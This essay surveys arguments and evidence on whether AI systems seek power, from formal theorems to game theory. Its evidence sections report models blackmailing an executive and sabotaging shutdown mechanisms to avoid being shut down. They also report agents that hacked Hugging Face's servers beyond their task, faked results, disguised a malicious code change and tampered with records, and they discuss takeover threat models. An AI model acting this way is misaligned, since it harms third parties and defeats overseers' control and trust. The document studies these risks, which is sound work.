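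Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that agents with little discounting would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They wrote that they did not yet understand formally when seeking power would disempower other agents. Any people in their model are part of the environment, and the model cannot represent them bargaining with the agent or retaliating against it.

The definition also counts options that the agent doesn't know how to use. For example, some choice of lottery numbers will win next week, but it would be odd to say that everyone who buys a ticket has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a variant that averages over the best policies the agent knows about. By that measure, an agent can gain power by learning, without moving to a different state. That seems closer to how a superintelligence would gain power over people who live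 in the same world and have the same physical options.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner at first drew strong conclusions from this work. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he predicted that most goals that can be formally specified would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He also estimated about a 70 per cent chance that misaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years unless AI research changed course, though he based that estimate on much more than the theorems.

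In the same year, Turner argued that a trained agent need not want reward at all. His essay *Reward is not the optimization target* describes reward as something that changes how an agent thinks during training. If training has never reinforced an AI's thoughts of seizing its own reward button, the AI has no particular reason to start seizing it. Turner compares this with drugs. If reward always became a learner's goal, a person's own learning process could force them to become an addict. He accepts that some algorithms provably reach an optimal policy under the right conditions. One of them, value iteration, keeps a table with an estimate for every state, which is practical only in an environment with few states.

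If Turner is right, we can't count the goals that trained agents will have by counting reward functions. An agent rewarded for high scores might learn to aim at finishing levels, pleasing its trainers, or doing nothing in particular once the game is over. This is a serious problem for applying the 2019 theorems directly to a language model.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that agents are optimal. It instead considers retargetable agents, whose behaviour someone could redirect by changing a setting, such as the reward in training. An agent given a number from 1 to 6 is retargetable if it chooses death only when the number is 1, but not if it chooses death for every number.

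Their theorem also gives the size of the majority. Suppose every setting that leads to shutdown can be turned into n settings that lead elsewhere, without any overlap. Then at least n times as many settings avoid shutdown as lead to it. With four end states, n is 3, which gives the 18 to 6 split found above. The earlier theorem showed only that most settings lead to the junction.

Turner and Tadepalli applied this to Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game that is hard for AI because rewards are rare. DQN, an early game-playing algorithm, never found its way out of the first room, so no change to the rewards could have made it leave. Algorithms that explore better, such as Go-Explore, can learn to leave if the reward is outside. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods are generally more retargetable and so more likely to produce agents that seek power. In 2022, they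 thought agents were harmless in this respect only because the agents could not yet learn the long series of actions needed to stay running against their designers' wishes.

The prediction for this game also depends on whether the agent responds to rewards for its immediate actions or for where it ends up, and the theorem does not settle which kind of agent training will produce. The player can move in four directions or jump. Suppose that only climbing down the ladder avoids death. If the agent responds to rewards for immediate actions, shuffling those rewards favours one of the four fatal actions in four cases out of five. If it responds to rewards for where it ends up, most reward functions favour the ladder. Turner and Tadepalli consider agents that respond to final outcomes more worrying but also more useful, and their usefulness is a reason to expect developers to build them.

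In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), DeepMind researchers Krakovna and Kramar tried to include the training process in the proof. They start from the goals that fit everything an agent did in training. In the game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so getting the coin and reaching the end are both goals that fit the agent's behavior.

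Rewards for situations that never came up in training had no effect on how the agent behaved during training, so Krakovna and Kramar can shuffle those rewards and always get another goal that fits the training. Suppose the agent meets a new situation in which it can either shut down or go on to any of n states that it can visit repeatedly. They prove that at least n / (n + 1) of the goals consistent with training favour avoiding shutdown, which is 75 per cent for three such states and 99 per cent for ninety-nine.

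The proof assumes that the agent has learned a goal, cares enough about the distant future, and cannot return to any situation it met in training. It also assumes that no reward is negative. If every future outside shutdown had a negative reward and shutdown had a reward of zero, shutting down would be best.

The most important assumption is that training picks at random among the goals that fit. Real training probably favours some goals over others, such as simpler ones, and a preference for rest after a task could be as simple as a preference for carrying on. Krakovna and Kramar list these assumptions and ask others to investigate how likely they are to hold. Their theorem still improves on a count of all possible goals. It shows that good behaviour in training need not determine how an agent behaves in a very different situation.

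### Why counting goals may predict little

Thorstad argues that the usefulness of power does not by itself show that agents will seek catastrophic amounts of it, and he thinks the theorems do not show this either. His first objection is that resisting shutdown is different from seeking to disempower people. Resistance to shutdown would explain why people couldn't easily stop an AI that already wanted to take over, but it doesn't show that an AI would want to. An agent might avoid shutdown by being so useful that nobody wants to switch it off, and it might want to keep running so that it can save whales.

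Thorstad also asks what would happen if designers replaced the single shutdown state with a large closed network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. Once inside, the agent has many things it can do but can never leave. Suppose that in the earlier example Dreamland has nine states and the agent can stay in any of them. With random rewards and no discounting, the best of the twelve possible end states is in Dreamland 75 per cent of the time, so most reward functions now favour going there.

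If that conclusion is right, there is an easy way to make AI safe. If it is wrong because an intelligent agent would see that these states are much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will choose. A defender could reply that real goals are mostly about the outside world, so an agent would distinguish between outcomes there but not between dreams. That seems right to me for most useful goals, but it is a claim about what goals AIs will have, and the symmetry argument was supposed to work without one.

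Thorstad's other objection is that the number of ways to rearrange an agent's goals doesn't show how likely a real agent is to have the rearranged goals. He values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. If blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 are added, 18 of the 24 ways to assign the four numbers give a crime the highest value. Lengthening the list of crimes doesn't make him more likely to commit one. He argues that, in the same way, a superintelligence reasonably good at learning values could reliably conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

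This is a strong objection to treating all rearrangements as equally likely. It is weaker against Krakovna and Kramar, who count only goals that training has failed to rule out. Thorstad's upbringing taught him not to rob people, but no AI has been trained in a position where it could overpower its developers. Whether good values would extend to that situation depends on how models generalise, which is a question for experiments.

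The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reached a similar conclusion in *Instrumental Divergence*. According to Thorstad, Gallow found that superintelligent agents may tend to favour choices that preserve their options. But disempowering people may not preserve options, since it could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. Tending to keep options also differs from tending to make them as secure as possible. Gallow concludes that showing AIs will seek power in a troubling way requires further assumptions about their goals.

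### When options can't be ranked by power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) examines what remains true in the idea of convergent power-seeking. He replaces streams of rewards with decision trees, where each path runs through the agent's choices and chance events to a single outcome. The agent gives every outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and picks the plan with the highest expected utility. From each position in the tree, the agent can bring about any of a set of lotteries, each of which assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes.

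To represent complete ignorance of an agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utilities at random under three conditions. No outcome gets special treatment, no pattern of utilities is ruled out in advance, and the agent almost never values all outcomes equally. He then tests four ways to say that one position gives more power than another:

| One position gives more power if its lotteries | What an agent with random goals does |
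|---|---|
| include all of the other's and more | is more likely to choose it |
| extend beyond the other's in every direction | is almost certain to choose it |
| include all of the other's and more, after relabelling the outcomes | is at least as likely to choose it |
| extend beyond the other's in every direction, after relabelling the outcomes | is more likely to choose it |

Survival usually gives an agent more power in the simplest of these senses. An agent that survives can still choose to do nothing, so it can get whatever would have happened without it, along with much else. Free information does the same, because the agent can ignore it. Money, energy and computing power may extend an agent's options in almost every direction, because they help with almost anything.

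Gallow warns that such results can become trivial, because power is useful by definition if it means the ability to pursue one's ends without cost. Tarsney replies that his results also show when an agent would accept a cost or a risk to gain power. If a position extends the agent's options in every direction, any agent with non-uniform goals will accept some small chance of a worse outcome to reach it.

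Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so the first two comparisons rarely apply to them. The two that allow relabelling cover more cases but still leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that ranking every pair by power requires more information about the agent's goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A veto lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. A boost gives one outcome a probability of one half and each of the others one sixth.

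| Agent's goals | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that dislikes only one outcome wants the veto, while an agent that likes only one outcome wants the boost. In both cases, each outcome is equally likely to be drawn as the exception, so if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, we have no reason to expect one pattern more than the other. Someone could still invent a score that ranks the veto and the boost, but it would not reliably predict which one an agent will choose.

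### Close to absolute power

The problem largely disappears for an agent that could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Both agents in the example would then get a utility of 1. No position is better than absolute power for an agent that maximises expected utility, whatever its goals. Nearly absolute power is nearly as good, because small changes in what an agent can bring about make only small changes in expected utility.

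This doesn't mean that every agent would try to get it. Suppose success gives an agent a utility of 1 and failure gives it 0. The agent should try only if its chance of success is higher than the utility it expects without trying. The hard-to-please agent with a boost expects a utility of one half, so it should try if its chance is better than 50 per cent. The easy-to-please agent with a veto already expects 1, so it should never take the risk. The coffee AI with a limit of 20,000 cups is much closer to the second agent than the first.

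Tarsney contrasts this with a world in which many agents hold each other in check. Even the strongest agent in that world can't hope for anything close to absolute power, and pursuing more power is risky and closes off other attractive options, such as a quiet life. The theorems are then little help in predicting what agents will do.

An AI that exceeds all humans combined could be in either situation. If it exceeds them only in how much thinking it does, it may have no realistic route to absolute power. If it would win a contest against a united humanity, its chance of success is high by definition, unless rival AIs stand in its way. Under the simple rule above, an agent with a 99 per cent chance of success does better to make an attempt if it expects less than 0.99 from restraint, while an agent with a 50 per cent chance does better only if it expects less than 0.5. As an AI's advantage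 over everyone else grows, restraint is the better choice for fewer goals, and people need to know less about the AI's goals to predict that it will be tempted to seek power.

The prediction still assumes that the AI maximises expected utility and has no aversion to seeking power. Tarsney doubts the usual argument that any sufficiently advanced agent must maximise expected utility. He also doesn't claim that AIs' goals will be random, and he thinks it is unclear whether unwanted tendencies will be hard to train out. But he points out that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be alarming. The result gives developers a reason to find out how an AI values power before it is strong enough to take it.

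An agent can also have power in Tarsney's sense without taking it from anyone else. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that any of them could get any topping just by asking. They all have absolute power over the pizza at once, but only because everyone is willing to give way. When an AI and people want different things and neither will defer, the AI can be sure of getting its way only if people can't prevent it. An AI with near-absolute power in such a conflict would already have disempowered humanity, even if it then treated people well.

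## What AI systems have done so far

Existing AI systems can't overpower humanity, but researchers can observe what they do when they could gain extra power or avoid being shut down. In each case it matters whether the system sought power or survival, whether it did so to complete an assigned task, and whether the setting pushed it to do so. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark (2023), an early test, scored AI agents on how much power they gained in text-based adventure games. Games often reward players for gaining power, so a high score is weak evidence of what an agent would do elsewhere. Later tests used simulated workplaces.

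### Blackmail in a fictional company

In June 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported how leading models behaved as email assistants in a fictional company. Each model could read messages revealing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose him. The highest blackmail rate was 96 per cent, according to Nolan (2025) in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was among the models that reached that rate, according to heise online's *Study*, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta used blackmail in 80 per cent of runs.

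The models that blackmailed the executive were trying to avoid shutdown, but why is less clear. In some versions of the experiment, the company's new plans conflicted with a goal the researchers had given the model, so staying in operation was a means to that goal. Some models leaked confidential documents over such a conflict even when nobody threatened to replace them. Anthropic concluded, in a passage quoted by NDTV, that this kind of misbehaviour "doesn't require self-preservation as a motivation". But some models also used blackmail when they faced replacement and had no conflicting goal to protect.

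The test's setup encouraged this behaviour. In a similar test a month earlier, Anthropic had left its Claude Opus 4 model only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail. Fortune (2025) reported that the model generally preferred ethical ways of preserving itself when it had any. Anthropic also described such extreme behaviour as rare and difficult to trigger.

*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends tests like these and points out that models from every developer misbehaved at similar rates. A mistake by one company is therefore unlikely to explain the misbehavior. But a test built to produce blackmail can't show how often a model would attempt it in ordinary use.

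The models may also have recognised the story as fiction. In one version, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it wrote that it thought the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was probably in a test. It therefore wasn't just playing along with an obvious fiction, and good behaviour in an obvious test is less reassuring as a result.

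### Models that resist shutdown

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. Some sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on. Palisade then told the models to allow the shutdown even if they hadn't finished, and said that this took priority over "literally any other instruction". Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter wording mostly reduced the resistance but didn't end it. Grok 4's resistance rose from 93 to 97 per cent of runs.

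In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a Google DeepMind team studied one of these tests more closely, using the written reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team concluded that the model resisted shutdown because it took the maths problems to be its main goal. The resistance disappeared once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. Palisade's researchers also attributed the behaviour mostly to something like a drive to complete tasks, and said they had never claimed that the models had a general wish to survive.

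On this account, the models resembled the AI that disables its off switch so that the office gets its coffee. One commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* called this narrow instrumental convergence, in which the model avoids shutdown because it would interrupt a particular task. General instrumental convergence would be a lasting tendency, learned in training, for the model to preserve itself whatever the task. Another commenter thought the model might recognise that survival helps with many goals but not consider this reason enough to disobey a clear instruction. The DeepMind result fits that explanation too, so it doesn't rule out a weak general tendency that clear instructions can override.

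### What newer models did in 2026

Researchers from Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested whether models would protect other models from shutdown. According to Fortune (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for another model in 99.7 per cent of trials when the two had a history of good relations.

The prompts did not stress the importance of completing any task, so zeal for a task is a less likely explanation. By contrast, a Google DeepMind team found that models almost never schemed or sabotaged anything to preserve themselves unless the prompt emphasised their goal, and that businesses almost never write such prompts. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, which concerned a companion's survival rather than the model's own.

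Instrumental convergence doesn't obviously predict that a model will protect a companion, because another model's survival is useful only if that model will help. Nothing in the published description suggests that it would. The models may instead have imitated the loyalty described in the human writing they were trained on. The friendly history that the researchers supplied also contributed to the behavior.

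In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic placed newer models in a fictional research project at an AI company. It looked for covert sabotage, in which a model secretly changes the work instead of refusing it or objecting. One of the examples involves Gemini 3.1 Pro. Several other models intervened without permission but said so. People can reverse a change they know about, so covert sabotage is much closer to taking control from them. A model that sabotages its own assignment can't be doing so because it is too eager to complete it, though it may be pursuing some other aim that the scenario suggested.

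### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They published their findings in August, the same month OpenAI published its own report.

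In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. The instructions ruled out other methods. But some of the flaws could not be used this way, so those tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another.

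OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could find it, and they began using the same place as a message board. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages there. About 1,200 agents had used the board by 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack. Around 95 per cent of those involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released publicly.

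One agent with a large computing budget took over an earlier agent's notes and began to hand out work. While active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work from it, directly or through others. The agents agreed on who owned each piece of work and how to veto a plan. After one accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. But one agent announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead.

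Karnofsky's argument that AIs could defeat humanity assumes that they can coordinate. These agents began coordinating within hours, without anyone asking them to. It probably helped that nearly all of them were copies of one model. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often understood messages that seemed to contain too little context, perhaps because the sender and the reader were so similar.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to some of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's infrastructure. The next day, OpenAI linked its tests to the attack on Hugging Face.

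On 27 June, one of OpenAI's security tools had flagged suspicious activity from an earlier ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. Carlsmith had expected smaller accidents to alert people before an AI did enormous damage. Here a small accident did set off an alarm, but the staff underestimated its significance.

### What the agents were after

Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They didn't submit these answers because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers found by a forbidden method. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI did not run that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed without the attack.

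The investigators used AI to label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials more generally | 66 |
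| Exploring whatever was there | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

OpenAI puts more weight on the second reason and describes the agents as cheats looking for solutions online. The labels give some support to both accounts. Around 60 agents were labelled as mainly trying to understand the scorer, and roughly 30 as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail.

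The agents sought power, meaning access that would let them do more. Most wanted it to pass the test, but two-thirds also showed a broader interest in credentials and infrastructure, often without a clear idea of how these would help. According to the investigators' paraphrase, one agent reasoned that general capabilities could be useful to its peers, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts.

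There is much less evidence that the agents sought survival. Some volunteered for experiments that could crash their own runs or make them fail their tasks, so that the others would learn something. Other agents pressured them to do it. One volunteer had a very large budget left, but it believed the scorer would reject its answer anyway and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." The agent that started the message board had passed its notes to a successor with more time to run. An agent that valued its own existence would have been more reluctant. Their behaviour fits Bostrom's point that an AI need not preserve itself if a copy can carry on with the same goal.

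Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because that would manipulate a real person, although this agent was probably involved in the hacking. More often the objection made no difference. One agent noted that the attack was out of bounds and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At most six agents considered telling a human, and none did.

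At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in tampering with their own records, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked results, all from small experiments. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents aimed to fool the scorer and rarely wrote about hiding from people. However, the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts. That model had taken part in the attack, so they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misreported its findings.

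The setting encouraged the attack but did not authorise it, and the agents knew this. OpenAI was testing hacking agents with some safeguards switched off, had given some of them impossible tasks, and let many run for days. It later found that the usual instructions for its commercial products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test.

OpenAI also traced some of the behaviour to training. It had asked one agent to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a site where users couldn't set the time. The agent took control of the computer and changed the time itself, and the training process rewarded it. OpenAI found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. An agent that has repeatedly earned reward by gaining extra access may learn to seek access whenever it is stuck, without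 working out each time why power would be useful.

### Power-seeking, zeal or mimicry

Before most of this evidence existed, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) predicted that advanced AI could learn misaligned goals in training and pursue them by acquiring resources, spreading and avoiding shutdown. People who share that fear can see early signs of such behavior in the July attack. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot". The agents acquired resources for an unwanted purpose, and they cooperated to do it on a scale that surprised their developer.

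Others think the systems tried too hard to do their jobs. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. OpenAI likewise blames impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. This view explains much of what happened, including the agents' fixation on the scorer.

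The two readings overlap more than their supporters' argument suggests. An agent that breaks into a company to pass a test is both overzealous and seeking power as a means to an end. The disagreement is over whether the agent has any goal beyond the test. If it has none, better tasks and clearer limits might solve most of the problem. An agent with another goal could behave well on every task until it had a chance to pursue it.

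In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry rejects much of the vocabulary used to describe AI behavior. He argues that language models show only "the appearance of deception", just as a chatbot that declares its love shows only the appearance of romance. His reason is that deception in biology benefits the deceiver. A moth doesn't know it has deceptive markings, but its genes become more common if the markings work. A deployed language model doesn't benefit in this way from being believed.

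He also thinks people use the word "goal" for two different things. Animals have drives that persist from one situation to the next, including a strong impulse to stay alive. AI systems have narrow targets that depend on the context, and they do nothing unless asked. He accepts that a system imitating deceptive people could be worrying enough.

The agents' willingness to sacrifice their own runs supports Boudry's view that they have no animal-like urge to survive. But an agent can seek power as a means to a goal without such an urge, or interests in his sense. One agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as temporary diagnostics, which could mislead the staff whether or not the agent had anything to gain in Boudry's sense. OpenAI's findings also complicate his claim that nothing rewards a model for deceiving well. He is talking about models after release,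 but cheating that goes undetected in training can earn reward and become more common in the finished model.

Boudry's claim that AI systems only pursue narrow targets may also become less true. One reader replied that AI had no goals until about a year ago, but that agents now pursue them for about an hour at a time and this period is growing quickly. The reader also attributed the Hugging Face incident to an AI that had run for longer. No one yet knows whether longer tasks will produce lasting goals.

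### How to tell the readings apart

The most informative test would end the agents' task but let them keep the access they had gained. Researchers could repeat the July test in a sealed copy of the internet, let the agents gain access to other systems, and then tell them that every answer had been accepted. Agents that sought access only to pass the test should stop, and give up their access when asked. An agent that kept or hid its access would seem to have another purpose for it.

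A single such case wouldn't settle the matter, because the agent might have misunderstood or continued out of habit. Researchers would need to see it keep power across many unrelated tasks, even when doing so lowered its score and nothing in the prompt suggested it. Ngo and colleagues describe a model as having an internal goal if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to outcomes it favours. An agent that found new ways to keep its access whenever researchers blocked the old ones would fit that description, and its behaviour would be hard to explain by Boudry's narrow targets. If the behaviour disappeared whenever researchers changed the story or the wording, his reading would be much more plausible.

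The results so far are mixed. Clear instructions ended Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to shutdown but not Grok 4's. Some models used blackmail even when they had no conflicting goal to protect, though the scenario was designed to elicit it. OpenAI and the investigators of the July attack had agreed not to cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances or how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should cover both and might take weeks or months.

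### From small tests to a much stronger AI

Even clear findings about current models would be weak evidence about an AI stronger than humanity, because no system so far has had a realistic chance of lasting control over people. In Tarsney's analysis, an agent should try for absolute power only when its chance of success is high enough. If that is right, a weak AI would show restraint whether it was safe or dangerous. Nobody can safely test a superintelligence by giving it a real opportunity to take over, and it might recognise a simulated opportunity as a test.

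It is also hard to predict how a more capable system would misbehave from how weaker ones have. The July agents cheated mostly on tasks that no model could solve. A more capable model would have less reason to cheat on tasks that were merely difficult for its predecessors, and its developers may have stopped rewarding cheating by then. But it would have more ways to cheat when it got stuck, and people would find the cheating harder to notice.

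Rare behaviour is also hard to rule out by testing. If 1,000 independent runs contain no attempt to seize power, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a million copies each doing one such task a day would make about 3,000 attempts a day.

The runs may not be independent when copies can communicate. Of 533 agents already active on the message board before the attack on Hugging Face, more than 90 per cent quickly joined the attack. Testing one agent at a time would miss attempts that begin when one copy finds an opportunity and tells the rest.

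## Whether domination is an evolutionarily stable strategy

Tests on current AI models can't show what a far stronger AI would do with a real chance to take control. Game theory can help work out whether fighting for control would be advantageous, given how everyone else behaves. Biologists have used it since the 1970s to explain why animals that could kill one another usually don't. Some people who doubt that AI would dominate humanity rely on the same game theory models, which support their view only when the two sides are fairly evenly matched.

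### What makes a strategy stable

When two stags compete for mates, they usually lock antlers and push until one gives up. According to Wikipedia's *Evolutionary game theory*, the animal behaviour researchers Niko Tinbergen and Konrad Lorenz thought that animals limited their fights for the good of the species. The British biologist John Maynard Smith pointed out that natural selection works mainly on individuals, so an animal that exploited its rivals' restraint should have more offspring, and restraint should die out.

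Maynard Smith and George Price offered another explanation in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973), which introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). Once an ESS is common in a population, no rare alternative can displace it. Maynard Smith credited Price with the idea in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory*.

To state this exactly, let E(I, J) be the average payoff to an individual that plays strategy I against one that plays J. In biology, the payoff is the effect on the number of offspring. Strategy I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, either

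E(I, I) > E(J, I)

or

E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J)

When nearly everyone plays I, a rare J-player meets almost only I-players. The first condition means that it does worse against them than they do against each other, so J dies out. If it does equally well, whether J spreads depends on the few contests that involve another J-player, and the second condition means that I does better in those. An ESS is therefore stricter than a Nash equilibrium, the standard idea of stability in economics, which requires only that nobody can do better by switching and so can allow an equally good alternative to spread by chance.

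The best strategy depends on what others are doing. In *Evolutionary biology*, Knight gives the example of large antlers, which are an advantage while they are rare. Once most stags have them, fights last longer and cause more injuries. A stag that puts slightly less energy into its antlers may then survive more winters and father more young.

### Hawks and doves

The best-known model of this kind is the Hawk-Dove game. Two equally strong animals compete for a prize worth V. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and it loses C if it gets hurt. A dove makes a show of fighting but retreats if its opponent attacks. Two doves share the prize.

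Suppose winning the prize adds 4 to a player's payoff and an injury subtracts 10. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning 4 or losing 10, so the average payoff to each is (4 − 10) / 2 = −3. The table gives the average payoff to the player named on the left.

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −3 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 |

All-out aggression isn't stable with these numbers. In a population of hawks everyone averages −3, and a lone dove does better by walking away with 0. Universal peace isn't stable either, because a lone hawk among doves gets 4 while they get 2. If a fraction p of the population are hawks, the averages are:

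hawk: −3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 7p

dove: 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p

The two payoffs are equal when p is 0.4. Below that level hawks do better than doves and become more common, and above it they do worse and become rarer. The population settles either with 40 per cent hawks or with every animal fighting in 40 per cent of its contests. This mix meets the second condition for an ESS because, against a rival strategy that fights with probability q, its payoff exceeds the rival's payoff against itself by 5(0.4 − q)², which is positive for any q except 0.4.

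"Stable" here means only that the mix is hard to displace. Everyone averages 1.2 in the stable population, but would get 2 if all were doves. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, found a worse outcome in contests that animals settle by waiting to see who gives up. When contestants follow the stable behaviour, they lose between them, on average, as much as the prize is worth.

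The result also depends on the prize being worth less than an injury takes away. The stable share of hawks is V / C, the value of the prize divided by the harm from an injury, which reaches 100 per cent when the two are equal. If the prize is worth 12 and an injury still subtracts 10, two hawks average 1 each, while a dove that meets a hawk gets 0. All-out aggression is then an ESS, even though a population of doves would average 6 each. For an AI, control of the world's resources could be a very large prize. A failed attempt would be a small injury if the AI lost only a few copies, but an enormous one if people deleted them all.

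Maynard Smith and Price also considered retaliators, animals that fight only when attacked. A hawk that meets only retaliators gets an average payoff of −3, while retaliators average 2 with one another. But doves do just as well as retaliators when there are no hawks, so doves can gradually become common by chance. Once doves make up more than five-sevenths of the population, a hawk does better than doves or retaliators. Human defences could decay in the same way if people went decades without needing to switch off an AI and let the equipment and skills for doing so lapse.

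### How a weaker player can win

People who expect an AI takeover often compare it with chess or Go, in which one player's gain is the other's loss and the cleverer player nearly always wins. Some critics object that most real interactions are repeated and can leave both sides better or worse off. In the Hawk-Dove game, for example, cleverness doesn't guarantee victory.

Economists call a similar game Chicken, after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver throws their steering wheel out of the window while the other watches, they can no longer swerve. The other driver's best response is then to swerve, even if they are much better at driving or reasoning. During the Cold War, some people argued for automatic nuclear retaliation on the same grounds. Retaliating after an attack may bring no benefit, so the threat is believable only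 if nobody can call off the retaliation.

In Chicken, a player can gain by giving up the option to back down, so a simple machine that can't back down may beat a much smarter opponent that can. People might use this against an AI by setting up a system that would automatically cut power to the AI's data centres if it attacked. The power-seeking theorems don't cover such cases because they assume a fixed environment, where having more options never hurts.

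But an AI could also make commitments, and might be better at it than people. It could rewrite its own code so that it couldn't back down, then show people the code. If both sides commit, neither can back down and they fight. A commitment also works only if the opponent would rather yield than fight, and a much stronger opponent may prefer to fight.

### When one side is stronger

The basic Hawk-Dove game assumes that hawks are equally matched. Suppose instead that the stronger side wins a fight with probability x, and that both sides know which of them is stronger. With the same prize and injury, their average payoffs from a fight are:

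stronger side: 4x − 10(1 − x) = 14x − 10

weaker side: 4(1 − x) − 10x = 4 − 14x

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Stronger side's average from a fight | Weaker side's average from a fight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −3 | −3 |
| 0.6 | −1.6 | −4.4 |
| 0.714 | 0 | −6 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | −7.2 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | −8.6 |

The rule "fight if stronger, yield if weaker" is an ESS, because when everyone follows it, neither side can gain by changing its behaviour. The stronger side always takes everything, worth 4, without a fight, and would get only 2 if it shared. The weaker side gets 0, and would get −3 or less if it fought. In this model, domination by the stronger side is therefore stable at any level of advantage.

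When the advantage is small, the reverse rule is also stable. If the weaker side always fights and the stronger side always yields, a stronger side that fought instead would average 14x − 10. This is negative when x is below 0.714, so the stronger side does better to yield.

Animals sometimes settle contests by a convention unrelated to strength. Maynard Smith describes an experiment in which the zoologist Hans Kummer left a male and a female hamadryas baboon together for fifteen minutes while a second male watched. When Kummer let the second male in, it didn't challenge the first. He later reversed the males' roles, using another female, and the newcomer again held back, so the outcome depended on which male had arrived first. Maynard Smith showed that this convention can be stable, but so can the opposite one, in which the newcomer wins, and whichever becomes established first will last.

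The economist Reinhard Selten proved in 1980 that if two opponents always have different roles and each knows its own, a strategy can be an ESS only if it prescribes one definite action for each role. This rules out mixtures like the 40 per cent of hawks. At x = 0.6, for instance, if the weaker side fought 56 per cent of the time and the stronger side 31 per cent, neither could do better by switching. But by Selten's result that balance isn't stable, and a small shift would send the population towards one of the two definite rules.

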